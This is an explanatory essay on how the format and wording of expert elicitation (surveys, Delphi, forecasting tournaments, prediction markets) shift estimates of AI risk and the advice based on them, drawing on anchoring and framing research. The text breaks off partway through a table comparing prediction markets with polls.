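# How the way experts are asked changes what they recommend about AI risk

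## What experts are asked for, and the main ways of asking

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgments from experts, in words or numbers. Governments, funders and AI companies use it to decide what to do about the risks of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control. The answers they get depend partly on how they ask. When researchers asked members of the public for the percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When they asked for the chance as "1 in X" and gave rare events such as death by lightning for comparison, the median answer was 1 in 30 million.

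A format consists of whom the organisers ask, the setting and wording of the questions, the feedback the experts get, and how the organisers score and combine the answers. The main formats are live interviews, one-off surveys, Delphi rounds, structured expert judgment, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets.

### Why AI strategy leans on expert opinion

*Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* (Bolger and Wright, 2016) argues that forecasters can do without expert judgment only when the problem is routine and short-term and objective data are plentiful. AI strategy meets none of these conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended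 settings, so nobody can list every possible failure. Reporting to incident databases is selective, and investigators often cannot tell how much of an incident to attribute to AI. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. Jackson and colleagues therefore see expert elicitation partly as a stopgap for poor evaluations, and they warn that relying on it heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

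Experts on AI risk also get little feedback on their estimates. Bolger and Wright argue that people judge uncertainty well only in "learnable" tasks, where experience can teach them to make reliable assessments. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. There are no past cases of societies building advanced AI from which to estimate the chance of disaster, and an expert who puts that chance at 5% may wait decades for any correction.

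People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Participants in the workshop thought that useful estimates need people who know both the state of AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity, and that such people are rare. Some suggested superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, as a partial substitute. Others doubted that a skilled generalist could judge, for example, how much a language model helps an attacker with one step of a cyberattack. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who studies public policy, writes that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions.

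Decision makers ask anyway because they often cannot wait. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy must be made before there is conclusive evidence, which defends it as a stopgap. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that nobody should treat it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

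### The three parts of a recommendation

A recommendation is advice to act, and it has three parts: a set of options, forecasts of each option's outcomes, and a weighing of those outcomes. This division comes from decision analysis. Keeney (2021), for example, starts with the decision maker's objectives and a set of alternatives, then compares the projected consequences of each alternative. Let *A* be the set of options, P(*o* | *a*) the probability of outcome *o* if the decision maker picks option *a*, and V(*o*) the value of that outcome. An adviser who reasons by expected value recommends the option in *A* with the largest sum, over all outcomes, of P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*).

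Not every adviser reasons this way, but the formula shows how advice can go wrong in one part while the others are sound. A panel might estimate every probability correctly and still give bad advice because the best option was not in *A*. Two experts might agree on every probability but recommend different things because one cares mainly about people alive today and the other about all future generations.

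Forecasts are also easy to misread, because the size of a risk is different from how much an action would change it. If no grant can change a 10% risk, but a grant would cut a 1% risk to 0.9%, a funder should spend the money on the 1% risk.

A format may be good at one of these jobs and useless for another. An interview can bring up an option that the interviewer had not thought of, but it is a poor way to get comparable probabilities from fifty people. A prediction market produces a probability and keeps it up to date, but traders can only price the options and outcomes that someone has written into the contracts. The economist Robin Hanson builds this limit into *Futarchy*, his scheme of government by markets, whose motto is "Vote Values, But Bet Beliefs". Citizens decide what counts as welfare, and traders estimate which policies would raise it. Researchers can also use formats in sequence.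 For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find out which questions were worth forecasting, and identified 75.

### The formats

In a live interview, a researcher or official talks with one expert at a time, using fixed questions or a loose list of topics. The interviewer can ask what a vague phrase means and follow up on unexpected answers. The researcher then has to sort the transcript into themes.

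In a one-off survey, organisers put the same written questions to many people, who each answer alone by rating items, choosing from a list or giving a number. The result is a spread of answers, usually reported with a median or a ranking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of these surveys in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outdo humans at every task. The median year was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The paper also lists the standard weaknesses of surveys. Framing effects occur when describing the same question differently changes people's answers. Anchoring occurs when a number or example people have already seen pulls their estimates towards it. Selection bias can arise because the people who choose to reply may not resemble those who do not.

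Delphi is a survey in rounds. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give reasons, the organisers send back a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as panel members, lists the method's principles as iterative rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor has less influence than in a meeting. The result is a set of revised ratings with arguments attached, such as the ratings of 24 AI risks that Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected from 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

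In structured expert judgment, experts give numerical ranges or whole probability distributions under a fixed protocol, and a formula combines them. In the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, experts also answer "seed" questions whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn, and those who do well on them get more weight on the main question. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the model was a key decision aid during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Another protocol, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), has come into use for AI risk. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate with a written rationale. The group then discusses its disagreements, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analysts pool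 the results. The experts don't have to reach agreement or change their first estimates.

In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the answers to the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score the forecasts against what happens. Forecasters may work in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in. The tournament produces probabilities, the arguments behind them, and a record of who was right. Organisers can't wait for the outcome of a question about the year 2100, so they need a substitute, such as scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers.

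In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, observers can read the price as a probability of roughly 30%. Hanson's proposal uses pairs of conditional estimates of welfare, one if the government adopts a policy and one if it does not. "Called-off" bets make these estimates possible because they stand only if their condition comes true and are refunded otherwise.

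### Ten million dollars, asked six ways

Suppose a funder wants to know: "How should we spend $10 million to reduce AI risk?" Every answer in the table below is invented.

| Format | What the funder has to ask | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Live interview | "What would you do with $10 million, and why?" | A story. Outside testers of AI models wait months for access, one expert says, so pay lawyers to draft a standard access contract. |
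| One-off survey | "Rate these 20 projects from 1 to 5." | A ranking. Outside testing comes first with a mean of 4.1, training for new researchers second with 3.9. |
| Delphi | The same ratings, with reasons, over three rounds | A revised ranking with arguments. Training drops to sixth after several experts write that recent trainees cannot find jobs. |
| Structured expert judgment | "If we spend the money on outside testing, how many more serious flaws will testers find before release in the next two years?" | A distribution. The weighted median is 12 flaws, with a 90% range from 1 to 60. |
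| Forecasting tournament | "Will three leading companies publish outside test reports by the end of 2028 if we fund testing? And if we do not?" | Two probabilities, 55% and 40%, with the forecasters' reasons |
| Prediction market | The same two questions, as called-off bets | Two prices, 52 cents and 41 cents, which move with the news |

Only the interviewer can ask the funder's original question. Paying lawyers cannot come first in the survey, because it was not among the 20 projects. But the interview provides no evidence on whether the lawyers would achieve anything.

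Structured judgment, tournaments and markets produce numerical estimates of effects, so the funder must replace "AI risk" with something people can count. Raising the chance of published test reports from 40% to 55% is worth $10 million only if such reports make AI safer, and the forecasters were not asked whether they do. Choosing the replacement is itself a judgment, which the funder usually makes alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, lists "conditional policy forecasts" of this general kind among its methods for finding promising policies (*About FRI*).

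The institute has also asked real people something close to the funder's question. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast long-term dangers to humanity. They also filled in questionnaires on how they would divide three resources among those dangers: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on them. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Yet superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on almost every question, as Rose Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute. The exception was that, after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI for the $50 billion.

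So estimates of the risk differed eightfold, but the spending advice was nearly the same. One explanation Hadshar offers is that participants thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin, whatever the size of the risk. She also cautions that if AI risk is completely intractable, it does not matter whether it is high or low. The answers to the allocation questions showed how participants would divide the money, but not what they thought it would accomplish.

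### Tests of trustworthiness

Research has not settled which of these procedures work best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which combined a review of methods with controlled experiments, found a lack of evidence behind recommendations on almost every choice an organiser makes. Someone commissioning advice can still examine a format on six points.

The first test of a forecast is its accuracy, which can be checked only once the question has resolved. For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not". A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters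 and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

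Stability under rewording means that the same question in different words gets the same answer. The gap of nearly six orders of magnitude between "percent" and "1 in X" answers is a failure of stability. Not every change is a failure, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Those last two are conditional forecasts, probabilities on the assumption that something else happens, and the experts were right to answer different questions differently. A headline that reports any one of the three figures as "the risk from AI" is misleading.

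The range of options offered matters because people overlook many things, including ones they care about. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants wrote down their objectives for important decisions and left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant. Something similar seems to hold for dangers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a poll in which people named threats to humanity in their own words, and only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Giving people a list corrects such omissions but limits them to what its author remembered.

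Averaging more experts' judgments helps less when their errors are correlated. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* experts has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred experts has a slightly higher error variance than the average of two independent ones. Collecting private first estimates, as IDEA does, protects independence, while discussion reduces it but lets experts share information. Social ties can also reduce independence before the experts are surveyed. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent much time discussing forecasts with one another, which may be why they predicted each other's answers so well in the tournament.

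Openness about the respondents is the easiest of the six to provide. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment, more than twenty times the AI experts' figure for extinction in the 2022 tournament. The question was broader than the tournament's, and the 89 respondents were hardly a random sample, since they had just attended a talk at Harvard about a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper states both facts, so readers can discount the number accordingly.

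## Experiments that change only the wording of the question

To measure how wording affects answers, researchers randomly divide people into groups and ask each group the same question in different words. Because the assignment is random, the groups should hold similar views, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the wording.

Comparing two separate surveys doesn't by itself show how much of the difference in their answers comes from the wording. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at the Harvard talk answered an adapted version of the question before the talk began, and their median was about 50%. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that the audience had chosen to attend, that their version added the word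 "unimpeded", that they ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

### Anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

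Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given and adjust too little. They saw the same pattern when students had five seconds to estimate a product. Students who read 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who read the numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Later psychologists offered another explanation, that asking whether the answer could be 65 brings to mind reasons it might be high.

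Professionals also anchor when they judge cases in their own field. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a real house and gave them information packets that differed only in the listing price. A $10,000 difference in listing price changed the agents' valuations by about $4,100, and those of business students with no experience of property by about $4,800. The agents denied that the listing price had influenced them.

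A listing price carries some information, because an owner presumably had a reason for choosing it. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested the effect of a number that carried no information about the case. A few dozen German legal professionals read a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. Those who rolled 9 proposed an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled 3.

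Anchoring has replicated well among ordinary participants. In the first *Many Labs* project (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions, on facts such as the height of Mount Everest, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects were larger than in the original study.

Asking people why a mentioned number might be wrong can also reduce its effect on their estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) mentioned either a high or a low price to German car experts, then asked them to value a used car. When the researchers also asked for reasons why the mentioned price might be wrong, the gap between the two groups' valuations shrank but did not disappear. An organiser can do the same with experts on AI risk, though it is simpler not to mention a number.

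Organisers often mention earlier estimates to participants. The background material for the 2022 tournament on existential risk included earlier expert estimates where these existed. Moving towards an earlier estimate can be reasonable, since it may reflect knowledge the participant lacks, but it makes the new answers less independent, so averaging them helps less.

### Percentages and odds

The gap between the public's "percent" and "1 in X" answers comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament and published in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and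 6% for the experts.

The institute then returned to the same sample with a follow-up survey. Respondents first read ten examples of probabilities, including:

- 1 in 2, the chance that a fair coin lands tails
- 1 in 300,000, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning
- 1 in 10 million, the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each danger. The median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. With about eight billion people alive, the public's 2% chance of extinction from AI implies 160 million expected deaths, while their 1 in 30 million implies fewer than 300.

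The form of the answer and the list of examples changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. People who think something is very unlikely may write 1 or 5 in a box marked "%" because they seldom see percentages with several zeros after the decimal point, while odds remind them of lotteries. The examples may have pulled answers towards tiny numbers, as the wheel pulled estimates towards 10. People may also have learned from the examples what tiny probabilities mean, in which case their second answers were better informed. To separate these effects, the institute would need to assign people randomly to four groups, which answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. This would also remove a third difference, since people gave the odds answers after they had already considered the question once.

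An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the tournament's own forecasts probably suffer from the same problem, but less. The employee's reasons were that most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the question had less influence on their answers, and that superforecasters are more fluent in probability than educated members of the public. This is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the odds wording lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their median chance of extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

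Surveys of AI researchers also raise the question of whether high risk estimates are confused attempts to express tiny probabilities. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the best-known survey, gives three reasons to doubt this in its *FAQ*. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers of 10% or more, which are hard to read as attempts to write a minuscule number. Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not, although they had presumably met other examples of rare events.

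The argument from whole numbers shows that rounding can't explain an answer of 5%, but it assumes that respondents already had a number in mind. Someone who has never thought of one may choose a point on the scale that feels low. The argument from experience is stronger, although people who already worried about AI may have been more inclined to think about it. As far as AI Impacts knows, researchers have observed the odds effect only once.

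How much the gap matters depends on how the decision maker uses the forecast. Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a tenfold difference in probability means a tenfold difference in expected damage, even when both probabilities are small. Someone who only wants to keep a risk under 5% cares about percentage points instead. When the starting figure is 5%, the change from percentages to odds matters for both uses of the forecast.

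### Split samples among AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, reports the largest wording experiments on AI experts. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, often giving random subsets different versions of a question.

In one experiment, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would be feasible within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, call the first kind of answer a quantile forecast and the second a probability forecast.

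Both versions ask how likely it is that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within a given number of years. The first gives a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and asks for the number of years, while the second gives the number of years (10, 20 or 50) and asks for the probability. In principle, the answers should lie on the same curve. In the first version, the probability reached 50% after 17 years, so it had to be above 50% at 20 years. In the second, it reached 50% only after 34 years, so it had to be below 50% at 20 years. The two groups should have held the same beliefs, but their answers contradict each other.

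Grace and colleagues found that the difference ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. They do not explain it, but the dates in the question may act as anchors, so that mentioning "50 years" makes a distant date seem ordinary. The gap between the two wordings was 17 years, larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. A funder who compared a survey using one wording with a later survey using the other could mistake the effect of the wording for news about AI, or miss real news because the wording hid it.

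The headline date of 2047 combines both versions. It comes from fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves, so it also depends on the choice of curve and the method of averaging. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code that lets anyone vary these choices.

The second experiment replaced "tasks" with "occupations". Respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For those asked about occupations, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the date for occupations was more than 60 years later in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023).

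This comparison is less clean than the one about years and probabilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues therefore say the gap is a framing effect only insofar as the two questions refer to the same event.

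In the third experiment, each respondent answered a general question about the long-run effects of machines that outdo humans at every task, dividing 100% probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What the question asks about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
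|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcomes, as one of five possibilities | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by advances in AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians are close together, and AI Impacts emphasises that every version produced a median of at least 5%. But a newspaper could truthfully report either that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of such a disaster or that most do not, depending on which version it cited.

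The medians in the table are also logically inconsistent, though no single respondent made the error. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from advances in AI, so it cannot be more likely, yet it got the higher median. The question limited to 100 years did produce a lower share than the question with no time limit, as it should.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported the same error among professional forecasters at a 1982 congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first. Naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, so people judge it more likely. Questions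 that name a mechanism, such as loss of control, may raise estimates for the same reason.

The general question has the opposite problem, because its answers are too low compared with those to the direct question in the second row. It asks respondents to assume that the machines exist and covers every extremely bad outcome, so its answers should be at least as high, but they averaged 9%, against 16% for the direct question. The list of alternatives probably lowered them, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes give some of it to each.

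Half the respondents in 2023 saw four examples of AI safety research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI. Both groups gave similar answers on how much society should prioritise such research, and 70% overall wanted it to have a higher priority. This is the question closest to a recommendation, but adding one example is a small change, and a larger one might still affect the answers.

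Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction, as every version does, promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He read the questions and declined to take part. AI Impacts replies that few people probably left for that reason, since only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and extinction first appears on the third page. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines also gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

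This addresses concerns about who took part better than concerns about wording, because respondents who had never thought about the subject are the most likely to be influenced by how the question is worded. To measure the effect Dietterich describes, AI Impacts would need a version that lets people describe bad outcomes without first mentioning extinction to them.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the journal version of the 2023 paper came out, still lists the results as coming soon. The group's most recent published answers are therefore from 2023, before three years of rapid progress.

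### Gains, losses and a slowdown

The wording of a question can also change which action people choose when their estimates stay the same. Kahneman and Tversky explained why in *Prospect Theory* (1979). When they offered people a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds or an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, four in five took the sure gain, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble, although its average loss was larger. Kahneman and Tversky called this switch from avoiding risk over gains to seeking it over losses the reflection effect.

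People judge gains and losses from a reference point, and a description can move the reference point without altering any outcome. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) with a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

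In this version, 72% chose A. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although the two descriptions give the same numbers of survivors and deaths.

In the *Many Labs* project, Klein and colleagues repeated the 600-lives problem and found the same switch in preferences at about half the original strength. Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 gambles with 4,098 people in 19 countries (*Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, 2020). The original results held for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker.

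Wording also affects physicians' treatment preferences. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues gave radiologists, students and patients figures on two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery offers better odds of surviving five years, but some patients die during or soon after the operation, while no one dies during radiation treatment. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. For example, the first group read that 90 patients survive surgery, and the second read that 10 die. Among the physicians, 16% preferred radiation when they read survival figures and 50% when they read mortality figures.

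Advice on slowing AI development could split in the same way. An official might ask one panel how many lives a two-year slowdown would save, and another how many benefits, such as new medicines, people would lose. The first panel's reference point is a world in which AI causes a disaster, so a slowdown looks like a gain. The second panel's is a world in which the medicines arrive on schedule, so a slowdown looks like a sure loss and carrying on looks like a gamble. If the panellists behave like Kahneman and Tversky's participants, the second panel will lean towards carrying on.

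However, the official could not attribute all of such a split to framing. Both versions of the disease problem described the same outcomes, while "lives saved" and "benefits lost" refer to different consequences, so mentioning medicines reminds a panel of something relevant. A clean test would give both panels the complete forecast for both options, including the deaths and the delayed medicines, and change only whether it counted people saved or people lost.

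Grace and colleagues asked a related question in a single wording, and none of the variations they report compares gains with losses. They asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace than the current one was chosen by 35%, a faster one by 39%, and the current one by 27%. These answers cannot show whether AI experts are prone to the effect, but a small one would matter. If a change of wording moved 5% of respondents from faster to slower, the slower side would lead by 40% to 34%. The shift among McNeil and colleagues' physicians was about seven times as large.

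### Which wording is nearer the truth

When two wordings of the same question give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The public's estimate of 5% is not wrong merely because a later estimate, given after a list of examples, was 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide when small changes in wording move it so far.

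Pooling the versions, as the researchers do for their dates, protects against relying on a single odd wording, but errors cancel only if they point in opposite directions. The result also depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%, because the larger number dominates, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 17,000. A funder could use these two figures to justify very different budgets, and the survey doesn't show which average is right.

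For questions about milestones, events can show which wording produced the more accurate forecasts. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved such problems. If the usual pattern held for that question, the version that fixed the years produced later dates and so was less accurate. One early milestone doesn't prove that the other version is better in general, since experts might equally be too optimistic about robots or surgery. The survey covers 39 tasks, so researchers can eventually compare the two wordings against a useful number of outcomes.

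Forecasts of extinction cannot be checked against a known frequency. Karger warns in the 80,000 Hours interview against assuming that the true figure lies within the range of the forecasts people gave. Researchers can instead test wordings on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and see which wording brings people's estimates closest to the true figure. A forum discussion of the institute's plans, headed *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests measuring how reliably each forecaster handles small probabilities and giving more weight to those who do it well. Such a test would show who can use small probabilities accurately, but those people may still not know whether a figure such as 1 in 300,000 is right for the risk from AI.

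## Experiments that run several formats on the same task

Researchers compare whole formats, rather than single wordings, by giving the same questions to groups working under different rules and checking the answers against the facts.

### Four formats and ten factual questions

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each format. Every group answered ten questions about percentages. One question, for example, gave the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 1900 (4.1%) and asked for the share in 2000. Accurate answers earned a bonus. The formats worked as follows:

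- In face-to-face meetings, members sat around a table and agreed on an estimate.
- In nominal groups, members made private estimates, discussed them, and then made new private estimates. The median of these was the group's answer.
- In Delphi groups, members typed estimates and comments into a computer, saw everyone's anonymous answers and comments, and estimated again. The median of the second round was the group's answer.
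- In prediction markets, members traded contracts for play money, and the last price was the group's answer.

| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Members' confidence in the group's answers (rank) | Members' satisfaction with the process (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 1 | 3 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 3 | 4 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | 4 | 2 |

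Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists to predict how accurate each format would be. The specialists' combined ranking put Delphi first and meetings last, as did the results. But across all ten questions, the differences between the four formats were small enough to be due to chance. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two and significantly less accurate on none, while markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three and significantly more accurate on none.

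Most of the gain came from averaging the members' private estimates, which an organiser could have done without any discussion or trading. The Delphi groups' answers were about 3.6 points closer to the truth than their members' initial private estimates, but only about half a point closer than the simple average of those estimates. For nominal groups and markets, the improvement on the simple average was even smaller and could have been due to chance.

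The participants' ratings mostly didn't match the accuracy results. Nominal groups got the best ratings on seven of eight measures, and meetings came second on six, although meetings had the largest average error. Delphi groups gave the most accurate answers, but their members reported more disagreement than anyone else and were less satisfied than people who had met in person. Markets got the worst ratings on six measures, and members found them by far the most difficult format. Only the ratings of confidence in the group's answers put the four formats in the same order as accuracy did, and with so few formats and such small differences in error, that match could easily be a coincidence. Graefe and Armstrong think people in meetings may have sensed that the group had not drawn out everything its members knew.

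Satisfaction also matters because people may ignore the results of a process they dislike. But an organiser who chose a format by how much experts enjoyed it would choose meetings over Delphi, and the accuracy results don't support that choice.

In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, a handful of students traded in each market and could not explain their trades to one another, which may be why the markets did poorly. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis, reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which markets did as well as Delphi.

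### Markets against scored polls

Pavel Atanasov, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, in 2017. Over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Some traded in prediction markets and were ranked by earnings, while others stated probabilities directly in prediction polls and were ranked by Brier score. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers randomly assigned people to a market, to polls they answered alone, or to polls they answered in teams of up to 15. They excluded superforecasters from the comparison.

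Which format was more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts, but the team polls beat the markets when the researchers pooled the team forecasts with a statistical formula. Their advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings of the three-step pooling formula for ordinary teams in a later season. The formula first kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts, since older ones missed the latest news. It then gave more weight to people with good records, so that the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as a forecaster of median accuracy. Finally, it pushed the weighted average *p* away from 50% by replacing it with *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a*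 + (1 − *p*)^*a*), with *a* = 1.5, which turns an average of 70% into 78%. The last step helps because individual forecasts tend to be too cautious. Each person has only part of the available information, and random error moves a forecast of 90% down more easily than up.

*Research summary prediction polling*, a review of the project's experiments, reports that working in teams improved accuracy by about 10%, while pooling forecasts by formula improved it by about 35% compared with an unweighted average. People who worked together forecast better than people who could only see one another's forecasts, who did better than people working alone. The review also notes that the comparison with markets was uneven, because none of the traders worked in teams and they traded without real money. The 2017 result therefore favours team polls with good pooling over markets of individual traders, but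 doesn't show that polls beat markets in general.

Atanasov and colleagues later compared the two formats again and also varied who took part. They used 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season and a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2.

| Format | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
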